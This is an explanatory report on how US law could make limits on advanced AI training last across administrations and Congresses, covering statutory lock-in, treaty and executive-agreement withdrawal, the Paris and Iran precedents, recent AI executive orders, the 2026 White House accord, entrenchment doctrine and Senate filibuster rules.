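# Binding future US governments to limits on AI: statutory lock-in and insulated agencies

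## What it means for one US government to bind the next

Binding a future government means designing the law so that whoever wins later elections will find a policy hard to reverse. This matters for advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because a limit on AI may need to last many years to do any good, but American voters elect the entire House of Representatives and a third of the Senate every two years, and the president every four.

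An AI restraint is a legal limit that the United States places on building or deploying advanced AI, such as a licence requirement, a cap on computing power or a pause. A government can make a restraint last in two main ways. The first is statutory lock-in, which means writing the policy into an Act of Congress so that a later president cannot end it alone. The second is to use an insulated agency, a public body designed so that elected officials cannot easily direct its decisions.

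An imaginary law, the licence statute, forbids anyone in the United States to carry out a training run above a set threshold of compute without a licence from a federal regulator, and penalises those who do. A training run is the long computation that turns data into an AI model, and compute is the number of arithmetic operations the run takes. A later government that disliked the statute could repeal the prohibition. It could also keep the prohibition but raise the threshold, license every applicant, or stop paying the staff who check compliance.

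### Why a rival would doubt the promise

Suppose the United States asks China to limit its training runs and offers the licence statute in return. Chinese officials would give up something now, but much of what they get back would arrive after the current president has left office, so that president's sincerity would give them little assurance. They would have to judge whether the next president and Congress will keep the bargain. If they expect the statute to disappear in 2029, their best reply is to keep building, or to sign and quietly prepare to resume. American officials who foresee that reply have less reason to make the offer.

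This is a commitment problem. Both sides would rather have a bargain that both keep than no bargain, but they fail to reach one because at least one side cannot show that it will keep its part. Each side doubts the other, but US law bears only on whether the United States will keep its part.

Diplomacy between the US and China in 2026 did not get far enough to test whether one US government can bind the next on AI. Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* saw distrust between the two countries as a danger. Shortly before Trump and Xi met in September, Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, judged a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely and narrower cooperation possible. The meeting produced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).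 In November the presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, though according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither side explained how that would work. Neither the dialogue nor the military agreement legally limits what an American company may train.

US companies have to make a similar guess. A developer deciding whether to build a data centre for training runs above the threshold has to judge whether the licence statute will still be in force, and still have any practical effect, when the building is finished.

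### Time inconsistency

A promise might fail because the next president wants something different, but the economists Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that it can also fail when nobody's aims change. They assumed a fixed social objective that everyone accepts, and policymakers who know exactly what their actions will do. Even then, policymakers who pick the best action at each moment end up with a worse result than policymakers who follow a rule, because people base today's decisions partly on what they expect the government to do later.

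Their simplest example is a flood plain. Society would be better off if nobody built houses there, but once houses are there, dams and levees are worth their cost. The government can announce that it will never build them, but people can work out that it will once there are a few streets of houses. So they build houses, and the Army Corps of Engineers then builds the levees, even though nobody has been stupid or malicious. A law against building houses there would have prevented this.

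The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004), written for their Nobel prize, explains the logic using two periods. In the first, the government announces a policy for the second, and people make decisions based on what they expect it to do. By the second period those decisions can no longer be changed, so a government that is free to choose again will ignore its policy's effect on them and will usually choose something other than what it announced. People foresee this and don't believe the announcement. A government that could bind itself in the first period would consider both that effect and the policy's effects in the second period, and would do better.

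Time inconsistency arises when the best policy to promise now is no longer the best policy to carry out later. Kydland and Prescott showed that the two policies are the same only if later policy does not influence earlier decisions or if that influence does not affect welfare. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stressed that the problem does not require conflict between groups, since it arises even in a society of identical households.

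In the AI case, the licence statute has achieved part of its purpose once China has slowed down. An American president who sincerely supported the bargain might then notice that a burst of large training runs would give the US a lead with unusually little effort, and Chinese officials can foresee that temptation.

The parallel is imperfect because the householders in the economic model are numerous, individually have little power, and cannot punish the government for going back on its word. China could respond to a US breach by resuming its own training, and fear of that gives Washington an incentive to keep the bargain that the flood-plain government lacked. The strength of that incentive depends on how quickly China would notice a breach and could catch up.

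A US restraint also has to survive opponents who never wanted the bargain. Kydland and Prescott also noted that a change of administration immediately alters what people expect, and therefore what they do. In both cases, the practical question for a foreign government is whether the sitting president is free to reconsider the restraint.

Their remedy was to have rules simple enough that anyone could see when a policymaker departed from them, and institutions that would make the rules hard to change except in an emergency. They suggested, for example, that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after a two-year delay. If changes to the licence statute worked that way, a vote to raise the threshold would give China two years' warning. However, a later Congress could repeal the delay along with the rule.

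### A later president and a later Congress

Laws ordinarily bind future presidents. The Supreme Court has held that the Constitution gives presidents no power to enact, amend or repeal statutes, and that repeal must go through the same process as enactment (both rulings are cited in Mulligan (2023), *International Law and Agreements*). The licence statute would therefore remain law under a president who had campaigned against it, though that president might not enforce it.

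Binding a future Congress is much harder, because a later Congress can repeal an ordinary law by the same procedure used to pass it. Entrenchment means making a law harder to repeal than it was to pass, whether through a formal rule or through practical obstacles. Supporters of limits on AI would have to rely mostly on practical obstacles, above all the Senate's usual need for 60 votes to end debate.

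A president can't undo a statute alone, but a later Congress can repeal it. A foreign government needs some assurance about both, and it should worry most about an election that gives opponents of the restraint the White House and both chambers of Congress.

### The legal forms and who can end them

A US restraint on AI could take any of seven legal forms. The table lists them roughly in order of the agreement needed to create each one.

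| Legal form | Who makes it | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary accord | The president or other officials, with a foreign government | The president alone |
| Executive order | The president, using power from the Constitution or a statute | Any later president; Congress too, if the order rests on power that Congress delegated |
| Executive agreement | The president, either alone or with authority from a statute or an earlier treaty | The president alone, if the president made it alone; otherwise the statute or treaty may set the terms |
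| Agency rule | A federal agency, using power from Congress | The agency, through a new rulemaking; Congress, by statute |
| Statute | Both chambers and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers over a veto | Congress, by a new statute |
| Treaty | The president, with two-thirds of the Senate | In modern practice, the president alone |
| Constitutional amendment | Normally two-thirds of both chambers, then three-quarters of the states | A further amendment |

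A voluntary accord creates no legal duty, though Mulligan notes that it can carry moral and political weight. An executive order can have the force of law, but only if it draws on a power the president already holds. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, traces that power to either Article II of the Constitution, which covers the presidency, or a grant from Congress. A president who wanted to impose the licence requirement by order would have to find an existing statute that allowed it, and the next president could revoke the order.

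More than 90 percent of US international agreements are executive agreements, according to an estimate cited in *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (Mulligan 2018). Nobody seriously disputes that a president can end an agreement that a president made alone. The law is less clear for agreements that Congress authorised. Congress can write exit terms into the authorising law, as it did when it required one year's notice for leaving the World Health Organization. In 2018 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose legal advice is controlling within the executive branch, concluded that a president may leave such an agreement unless the statute restricts withdrawal. Some scholars disagreed, and no court settled the point. The United States left both the Paris climate agreement and the Iran nuclear deal on a president's decision, and Mulligan examined the law on each.

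An agency rule takes longer to undo than an executive order because the Administrative Procedure Act sets out steps an agency must follow before it acts, and courts can review whether it followed them. A new president can still appoint people who will start repealing the rule.

Treaties are normally harder to make than statutes because they need two-thirds of the Senate. They may still be easier to undo, since a president can probably withdraw from one without anyone's approval. Presidents and Congress shared the power to end treaties in the nineteenth century, but presidents began ending them alone in the twentieth. When members of Congress sued over President Carter's termination of a defence treaty with Taiwan, the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without deciding whether he had the power to end it. In 2020 the Office of Legal Counsel claimed that this power belongs exclusively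 to the president and that Congress cannot even require advance notice. That opinion guides the executive branch but does not bind the courts.

Congress can also override a treaty inside the United States by passing a later statute, because courts apply whichever is more recent. Many treaty provisions have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out. This need for a separate law is useful for a bargain with China, because if a president left the treaty, the licence statute would stay in force until Congress repealed it, unless its wording tied it to the treaty.

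A constitutional amendment would bind both presidents and Congress, but 38 of the 50 states would have to ratify it, and the Constitution would be an odd place for a technical threshold. A statute is therefore the easiest to obtain of the forms that a president cannot legally end alone.

### How a bill becomes law

A bill to repeal the licence statute follows the same route as a bill to create it. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) describes the usual stages. A member of either chamber introduces the bill, which normally goes to a committee. Committees receive far more bills than they can pursue, and the chair largely decides which ones get attention. If the committee takes the bill up, its members debate amendments and vote on whether to report it to the full chamber. In the House, the majority party's leaders control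 which bills reach the floor, and a simple majority can generally pass them. In the Senate, members usually have to vote to end debate, a step called cloture, before they can vote on the bill itself. Both chambers must then agree on identical text. A joint resolution can become law by the same route.

The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign the bill or veto it. If the president does neither, the bill becomes law when the ten days run out, unless Congress has adjourned in the meantime. In that case the bill dies, and Congress cannot override this "pocket veto".

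Overriding an ordinary veto takes two-thirds of the members voting in each chamber, which is 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. The chamber where the bill began votes first, and if the override fails there, the other chamber cannot vote on it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Veto Override Procedure in the House and Senate* (2015). Ballotpedia's *U.S. presidents* lists 2,596 vetoes up to December 2024, of which Congress overrode 112, or about 4 percent. Those figures leave out bills that Congress weakened or abandoned because it expected a veto.

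A president who supports the licence statute can veto its repeal, and the veto will stand if 34 senators or 146 representatives vote to sustain it. A president who opposes the statute cannot repeal it alone, but can veto any bill to repair it, such as one that lowers the threshold once developers learn to build equally capable models with less compute. A restraint that Congress must regularly update is therefore more exposed to one hostile president than a restraint that can work for years as originally written.

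### What a designer has to decide

Anyone drafting the licence statute would have to answer these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Which legal form should carry the limit, given how much a president can end alone?
2. How far can the Congress that passes it make repeal harder for a later Congress?
3. How should the text define the threshold and the training run, so that an agency cannot interpret the limit away and a court will uphold it?
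4. Who may relax the limit, and what happens if a president asks to relax it and Congress does nothing?
5. Who grants the licences, and can the president dismiss or overrule them? What do the Federal Reserve and the nuclear regulators offer as models?
6. Should the law ban the activity itself, or cut off federal money for it, or both?
7. Should the limit expire, tighten automatically when some stated event occurs, or come up for review on a fixed date?
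8. What can Congress, the courts or anyone else do if a president simply does not carry the law out?
9. How much freedom to change course is it worth giving up, when the limit itself may turn out to be wrong?

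## Commitments a president can end alone

A drafter should first check whether the next president could end a proposed commitment with a signature. Two major American promises of the 2010s, on climate change and on Iran's nuclear programme, ended this way under the next president. The main federal measures on advanced AI since 2023 have been just as easy to undo.

### The Paris Agreement

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own target for greenhouse gas emissions and reports on its progress. President Obama joined without asking the Senate. His administration argued that the United States already belonged to the UN climate convention of 1992, to which the Senate had consented, and that the new agreement did not make the emissions targets legally binding. In the last hours of the Paris talks, American negotiators insisted on changing "shall" to "should" in a sentence about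 rich countries' emissions cuts, because a binding duty might have needed a Senate vote that Obama would have lost.

Obama and Xi Jinping submitted their countries' acceptances of the Paris Agreement together in Hangzhou. The United States has since left the agreement twice, while China has remained in it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | Obama joins |
| June 2017 | President Trump announces that the United States will leave |
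| 4 November 2019 | The United States gives formal notice |
| 4 November 2020 | The exit takes effect |
| 20 January 2021 | President Biden signs the papers to rejoin, and membership resumes 30 days later |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump, back in office, orders a second exit, and formal notice follows within a week |
| 27 January 2026 | The second exit takes effect |

Trump's first withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took more than three years because of the agreement's own terms, not US law. A country cannot give notice during its first three years of membership, and withdrawal takes effect a year after notice. The first withdrawal therefore took effect one day after the 2020 election, and Biden reversed it within months. By 2025 the three-year bar had expired, so the second withdrawal took only a year.

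In January 2026 Trump also decided to leave the 1992 convention, in a memorandum that covered 66 international bodies. The Senate's consent to the convention did not stop him, but it may help a successor return. Only members of the convention can belong to the Paris Agreement, so a president who wanted to rejoin the agreement would have to rejoin the convention first. The legal scholar Jean Galbraith argued in *Rejoining Treaties* (2020) that the Senate's original consent still allows a president to do this. If courts or senators disagreed, the United States would need a new two-thirds vote in the Senate to rejoin, even though a president had decided alone to leave.

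### The Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran was closer to the bargain with China imagined earlier, because a rival limited a dangerous technology in return for American promises that would have to hold for many years. Iran agreed to admit inspectors and, for 15 years, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent and keep no more than 300 kilograms of it. In return, the United States and its partners lifted sanctions.

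The State Department told Congress in November 2015 that the Iran nuclear deal was an unsigned set of political commitments, not a treaty or an executive agreement. The US promise of sanctions relief was also legally weak. Congress's sanctions statutes stayed on the books, and Obama suspended them under waiver provisions, which let the president set a statute aside in a given case. The waivers lapsed every few months unless the president renewed them.

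In March 2015, four months before negotiators finished the deal, Senator Tom Cotton and 46 other Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that, without approval from Congress, it would be a mere executive agreement, which the next president could revoke at once and later Congresses could change. They added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while many of them would still be in the Senate. The signatories wanted the talks to fail, so Iran had reason to discount the warning, but they were right. Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, answered that revoking the deal would violate international law. That was a weak defence once the State Department had called the deal a political commitment. Congress reviewed the deal later in 2015 and did not block it, but never voted to approve it.

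Trump left the Iran nuclear deal on 8 May 2018. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors monitored Iran's side, had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its nuclear limits. Trump objected to the deal's terms, including that some limits would expire and that none covered missiles. By November he had restored the American sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about a year, exceeded the caps on its stockpile and on enrichment in July 2019, and was enriching uranium to 60 percent by April 2021. In 2025 the UN sanctions also returned, through the deal's "snapback" procedure.

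A rival's ability to retaliate deters a president from abandoning an agreement only if the president believes the restraint is worth having. Iran could retaliate when the United States left the nuclear deal, and did, but the prospect did not deter a president who had thought the deal was bad from the start. China could do far more damage to American interests by resuming large training runs than Iran could by enriching uranium, so the deterrent would be stronger in the AI case, but it would still depend on the president's view of the agreement.

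### How much the legal form explains

The form of these two commitments made them easy to leave. Trump needed no vote in Congress, and opponents of withdrawal had little basis for a lawsuit. If Obama had sent both to the Senate as treaties, he would almost certainly have fallen short of the required two-thirds, because Republicans held 54 seats in 2015. A commitment that cannot get those votes already has powerful opponents, and one of them may become president.

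Ratification would probably not have stopped Trump. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union, which restricted missile defences, by 88 votes to 2 in 1972. President George W. Bush gave notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and the United States left the treaty six months later. Members of the House sued him, but a federal judge dismissed the case. The Senate approved the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty by 93 votes to 5 in 1988, and Trump ended American participation in 2019 after accusing Russia of deploying a missile that the treaty banned.

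The Supreme Court dismissed *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979), the case about the defence treaty with Taiwan, without settling the question, and the justices who voted to dismiss it disagreed on why. Four thought the dispute was political and courts should stay out of it. Justice Powell thought it was too early to decide because Congress as a body had not opposed the president. If it had, he would have been willing to rule. Only Justice Brennan would have upheld Carter's action on its merits.

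Powell's opinion suggests that a drafter can try having Congress forbid withdrawal in advance. Congress did this for NATO in December 2023, barring presidents from leaving without a two-thirds Senate vote or an Act of Congress. However, the Office of Legal Counsel's 2020 opinion on ending treaties would give a president grounds to ignore such a law. Someone with a right to sue would then have to persuade a court to take the case.

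The sanctions statutes outlasted both the Iran deal and the president who made it. Trump could restore sanctions so quickly because Congress had never repealed those statutes. The United States had promised Iran that it would suspend sanctions, but in a bargain with China it would promise to maintain a limit, so a lasting statute would help it keep its promise. If the licence statute contained a broad waiver, though, the president could suspend the limit just as Obama suspended the sanctions.

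### Whether agreements backed by Congress last longer

Both missile treaties lasted about 30 years. The United States stayed in the Paris Agreement for four years the first time, and in the Iran deal for less than three. Four famous cases are weak evidence, but several scholars have studied the question more broadly.

The political scientist Lisa Martin argued in *Democratic Commitments* (2000) that involving the legislature makes a country's promises more credible, because objections come out before the deal is made and the legislators who must later pass laws and fund it have already agreed to it. Part of her evidence was that European Union countries whose parliaments closely supervised European policy tended to be better at putting European rules into national law.

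In *Treaties' End* (2008), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway argued, mainly on legal and institutional grounds, that ordinary majorities in both chambers of Congress, rather than two-thirds of the Senate, should approve most international agreements. The same vote could then change domestic law, and she thought a president would have less freedom to withdraw from such an agreement alone. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2018 opinion has since weakened that last point, except where Congress writes exit terms into the statute.

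Julian Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* (2019) compared how long treaties and executive agreements remained in force. Treaties lasted longer, which raises a problem for Hathaway's proposal to replace them with executive agreements.

None of this research can easily separate the effect of an agreement's legal form from the reasons for choosing that form. Martin argued in a 2005 article, *The President and International Commitments*, that presidents use treaties for the agreements they value most, partly to show other countries that they are serious. Those agreements might have lasted just as long in another form. Most international agreements also concern routine matters such as tax, aid and extradition, and very few require the United States to give up a possible lead over a rival. A foreign government can reasonably treat broad support in Congress as a good sign that an agreement will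 last, but the evidence does not show that a formal vote would keep an agreement in place if half of Congress dislikes it.

### Reversals of AI policy

Presidents have acted on AI mostly without Congress. In October 2023 Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required developers to tell the government about any training run above 10^26 operations and to share the results of their safety tests. The order drew on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government gather information from industry. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule to make the reports regular but had not finished it when Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He revoked dozens of Biden's other actions the same day, and three days later he told agencies to find and undo what they had done under the AI order. *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy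 Development and Use*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, now lists the order as defunct.

A president can also end some agency rules quickly, although rules are supposed to be more durable. In its last days in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the "diffusion" rule, which capped the number of advanced AI chips that most countries could buy and restricted exports of the most capable closed models. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. Congress has exempted export controls from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, so the steps that usually slow a repeal did not apply. Because staff were not enforcing the rule, companies could disregard it even though no one had formally repealed it.

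Policy then shifted within a single presidency. On 2 June, the White House issued Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) describes it as a sharp turn by an administration that had stressed deregulation. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May, after inviting leading AI executives.

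The order told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under it, developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models the framework covers, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Under the White House text, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or approval before release, and nobody can enforce the order against the government in court. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* later reported an official's statement that the framework was final. A future president could cancel all of this, and developers can decline to take part even while it is in force.

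Wang (2026), in *美发布新版人工智能行政令* ("US Issues New AI Executive Order"), described the same order in a Chinese defence newspaper. Early versions had allowed the government 90 days of access, some in the industry had pressed for 14, and the White House settled on 30. Wang thought that the order used the word "voluntary" to reduce companies' resistance, and that the standards could harden over time. But the article also described the framework as a way for the government to secure frontier models for a new AI military-industrial complex. The article shows how a Chinese reader could take an American safety measure for part of an arms build-up, though it is not Beijing's official assessment.

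### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI). The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). Some of them were already doing part of this. The text is a page long, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) described it as deliberately light-touch.

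Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*, "almost like a constitution". It has no legal force, as Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* noted. The president or any of the companies can drop it, and it doesn't limit what the companies may train. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to stifle the technology and said, about cooperation with China, that he saw no reason to do anything while the United States was ahead.

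The accord has become more specific since then. A task force led by the director of national intelligence adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for settling how the government should handle AI (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). In December the companies accepted their first deadlines, listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee by then. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

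Auditors and board committees might outlast the administration if companies find them useful, or if investors and insurers come to expect them. That would improve safety, but China could not rely on it, because a company that fell behind its competitors could legally dismiss its auditor.

The accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." The Biden administration made a similar assumption in July 2023, when it obtained voluntary safety commitments from leading AI companies. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) says the companies intended those commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. Three years later, the task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first official meeting, Stan reported.

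## What one Congress can and cannot do to the next

A clause in the licence statute forbidding later Congresses to repeal it would have no legal effect. American courts follow a rule against legislative entrenchment, under which one legislature cannot take away its successors' power to change ordinary law. Congress can still create practical obstacles to repeal, and such obstacles have kept controversial laws in force for decades.

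### The rule and where it comes from

William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, reasoned that an earlier Parliament cannot bind a later one, because Parliament always has the same absolute authority and has no superior. Chief Justice John Marshall applied the principle to American legislatures in *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810). Georgia's legislature had sold millions of acres after land companies bribed most of its members, and the next legislature cancelled the sale. Marshall agreed that a legislature can repeal any general law that an earlier one could pass. But he held that a repeal could not take back property that had already changed hands, partly because the Constitution forbids states to impair contracts, and he ruled for the people who had since bought the land.

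In 1879 the Supreme Court applied the rule to an Ohio law that had "permanently established" the town of Canfield as a county seat and held that a later legislature could move the seat. Judges still rely on the principle. Notice & Comment, a blog on regulatory law, describes a recent opinion in which Judge Bumatay drew on *Fletcher*, Blackstone and James Madison and argued that entrenchment conflicts with representative government.

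Congress has also tried telling its successors what words to use. Under an 1871 statute, people who committed a crime before Congress reduced the penalty still face the old one unless the new law expressly provides otherwise. In 2010 Congress cut the penalties for crack cocaine without mentioning people who had offended but had not yet been sentenced. In *Dorsey v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court voted five to four to give them the lighter penalties. The majority held that a later Congress need not use express words if its meaning is otherwise clear. Justice Scalia, writing for the four dissenters, did not think the 2010 law was clear enough, but he agreed that Congress cannot require its successors to use express words.

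All nine justices therefore rejected that kind of requirement, though the majority kept the 1871 statute as a background principle for reading later laws. A similar clause in the licence statute might stop a court from reading a vague later Act as an accidental repeal, but it would not stop a Congress that plainly meant to lift the limit.

### The argument for letting Congress bind itself

In *Legislative Entrenchment*, the legal scholars Posner and Vermeule (2002) argued that courts should abandon the rule against entrenchment. They first showed that entrenchment is logically possible. Suppose a law bans bicycles in the park and adds that only a two-thirds majority may lift the ban. A simple majority could repeal the two-thirds requirement and then the ban. Congress can prevent this by requiring a two-thirds majority to repeal the requirement too. A later majority might still evade the law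 by redefining "bicycle" or telling the park police to concentrate on litter, but Posner and Vermeule answered that courts deal with evasions of every kind of law.

They then argued that nothing in the Constitution forbids entrenchment. They thought Blackstone's point about equal authority does not settle the matter, because a rule that lets every Congress bind its successors also treats all Congresses alike. Congress may already decide in advance that a law will expire, and they saw no principled reason to stop it from deciding in advance that a law will stay in force.

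One objection to letting a statute bind later Congresses is that, under Article I, a bill becomes law once both chambers have passed it and the president has signed it. Posner and Vermeule replied that these steps show only that Congress has validly enacted a law, which can still lose to something else, as a censorship law loses to the First Amendment. But the First Amendment outranks a statute, whereas an earlier statute has the same rank as a later one. Their example therefore doesn't settle the dispute, which is about whether one statute can defeat another of equal rank.

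Posner and Vermeule also thought that entrenchment would be useful, mainly because it would let a government make believable promises. In one of their examples, a Congress that wants to show resolve to a foreign adversary could pass a large military budget that a later Congress could cut only by a two-thirds vote. Without that power, it might station troops abroad, knowing that a later government would find them politically hard to withdraw. Later majorities might dislike the budget but prefer it to the deployment.

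They answered the complaint that entrenchment defeats majority rule with another example about a park. Congress replaces the smooth paths with gravel, and a later majority that wants bicycles cannot find the money to repave them. Nobody calls the gravel unconstitutional, though it frustrates the majority as surely as a rule requiring a two-thirds vote would. The comparison shows that the line between legal and practical obstacles is hard to justify in theory. But the later majority can at least decide that repaving is worth the price, a choice the two-thirds rule would deny it.

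In reply, Roberts and Chemerinsky (2003) defended the traditional rule in *Entrenchment of Ordinary Legislation*. Sterk (2003) objected that entrenchment would burden later generations and let interest groups lock in favours. Sterk also pointed out that Posner and Vermeule had taken no position on whether courts should enforce an entrenched law, and thought this left their case incoherent. This omission matters more to a foreign government than any other part of the debate, because if no court would strike down the repeal of the licence statute, a promise not to repeal it would depend on later members of Congress feeling bound by it.

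### The Medicare board

Congress put a restriction of this kind into the Affordable Care Act of 2010. The Act created the 15-seat Independent Payment Advisory Board to propose savings whenever spending per person in Medicare, the federal health programme for older people, was on course to exceed a target. The savings would take effect automatically unless Congress passed a substitute. To protect unpopular decisions from lobbying, the Act also allowed only one way to abolish the process. Members had to introduce a joint resolution by 1 February 2017, and Congress had to enact it by 15 August of that year with the votes of three-fifths of all members in each chamber.

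Congress let those dates pass, then abolished the board in February 2018 through a clause in a large budget law. The Senate passed the law by 71 votes to 28 and the House by 240 to 186. The House vote was 21 short of three-fifths of its members. The repeal took effect even though it broke the 2010 Act's conditions on both timing and votes.

The board was politically vulnerable because no president ever appointed anyone to it and Medicare spending never triggered its powers. Even so, it survived for almost eight years. The House voted to abolish it in 2012 and 2015, but the Senate and the prospect of President Obama's veto protected it. Once Obama had left office and repeal could be included in a budget deal that most senators wanted, the special conditions on repeal did not protect the board.

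### Promises that cost money to break

A contract can make a change of law expensive without forbidding it. During the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s, federal regulators persuaded healthy savings banks to take over failing ones by promising that they could count goodwill, an intangible asset, towards the capital that the law required them to hold. Congress largely ended this practice in 1989. Three of the banks no longer met the capital requirements, and regulators seized two of them.

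In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its contracts with three banks. Justice Souter's lead opinion reconciled this with the rule that one Congress cannot bind the next by reading the contracts as promises to cover the banks' losses if Congress changed the law, rather than promises that the law would stay the same. Congress could still change the law, but the government had to pay damages if it did.

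The licence statute would not give anyone such a claim by itself, because courts presume that an ordinary regulatory law sets policy rather than creating a contract. To create a claim, the government would have to sign separate agreements, for instance with data-centre owners who install equipment that records training runs, and promise to compensate them if the scheme ended early. Damages normally cover the other party's losses. The largest developers have the most money at stake, but they would have nothing to claim because lifting a limit on AI would free them from a burden. The government would owe money mainly to auditors and equipment suppliers, and a Congress that wanted to win a technological race would probably pay it.

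### The votes that repeal would need

The stronger protection is the ordinary procedure for passing bills, because a repeal has to pass every step of it. The numbers in the table apply when all seats are filled and every member votes.

| Step | Votes needed for repeal | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| House committee and floor | 218 of 435 | The majority party's leaders, usually, or 218 members |
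| Senate cloture | 60 of 100 | 41 senators |
| Senate passage | 51, or 50 and the vice president | 51 senators, or 50 if the vice president does not break the tie for repeal |
| President | A signature, or no action for ten days while Congress is in session | The president, by veto |
| Override of a veto | 290 representatives and 67 senators | 146 representatives or 34 senators |

Suppose the licence statute passes the Senate 60 to 40. Opponents would need 60 votes for cloture on a repeal bill, so they would have to replace or convert 20 supporters. In November 2026 Democrats took nine Republican-held seats, which *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle* (Mesa, 2026) calls the party's best midterm result in decades. Replacing 20 supporters would take more than two elections on that scale, with every seat that changed hands going from a supporter of the statute to an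 opponent.

Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats from January 2027, their most since 2009 (Greene, 2026, *Will Democrats Seek to Reform the Filibuster After Retaking the Senate?*). That is a strong majority, but it is still four votes short of cloture and 11 short of overriding a veto by President Trump.

These figures overstate the protection because congressional leaders can put a repeal into a spending package or the yearly defence bill, as they did with the Medicare board. To stop the repeal, 41 senators who support the restraint would then have to block everything else in the package too.

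### Ways round the 60 votes

Budget reconciliation lets the Senate pass certain bills on spending, taxes and the debt limit by a simple majority. Under the Byrd rule, any senator can object to a provision that has no effect on the budget, or whose budget effect is merely incidental to its policy. Overcoming a valid objection takes 60 votes. A provision that only repealed the licence requirement would almost certainly violate the rule.

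Congress can sometimes weaken a law by changing its penalties or funding instead. The Affordable Care Act required most people to have health insurance or pay a penalty. In 2017 Republicans used reconciliation to set the penalty at zero, leaving nothing to enforce the requirement. Opponents of the licence statute could try the same with its fines, but they would have a harder argument under the Byrd rule, because millions of people paid the insurance penalty and very few companies would pay a fine for an unlicensed training run. If the regulator had permanent funding, however, a simple majority could probably cut that funding.

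Reconciliation has already come close to changing AI policy. In 2025 Senate Republicans rewrote a proposed moratorium on state AI laws as a condition of federal broadband money, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, let it stay in a reconciliation bill. The moratorium failed for lack of support rather than on procedural grounds, when senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

A majority can also change the 60-vote requirement itself, although the Senate's written rules call for two-thirds of those voting to end debate on a rule change. The pressure group Common Cause sued to have the filibuster, the practice of blocking a bill by refusing to end debate, declared unconstitutional, but a federal court dismissed the case without deciding that question. Point of Order's *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* (2013), a commentary on the dispute, noted that the rule on cloture, the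 vote to end debate, is only one of many internal rules that can frustrate a majority, and that nobody thinks all of them violate the principle against entrenchment.

Senators have not needed the courts, because a simple majority can reinterpret the Senate's rules through a manoeuvre called the nuclear option. Democrats used it in 2013 to end the 60-vote threshold for most nominations, and Republicans extended the change to Supreme Court nominations in 2017. It was used most recently in September 2025, when Republicans wanted to confirm 48 of Trump's nominees as a group. They first obtained a ruling that the rules forbade this, so that they could overturn it. Majority leader John Thune appealed, and senators voted 53 to 45 to reject the ruling. That set a new precedent, and the Senate voted 53 to 43 the same day to end debate on the measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Consideration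 of Nominations En Bloc* describes this as a two-stage process in which a simple majority is enough throughout.

All three changes concerned nominations. The filibuster for legislation still stands in December 2026, having survived attempts by both parties to weaken or abolish it. In January 2022 Democrats tried to weaken it for a voting rights bill, but Mesa recounts that two of their own senators sided with the Republicans. During 2026 Trump pressed Senate Republicans to abolish it to pass a voter ID bill. Some senators responded by stating their positions in writing, and Thune repeatedly told the president's allies that he did not have the votes.

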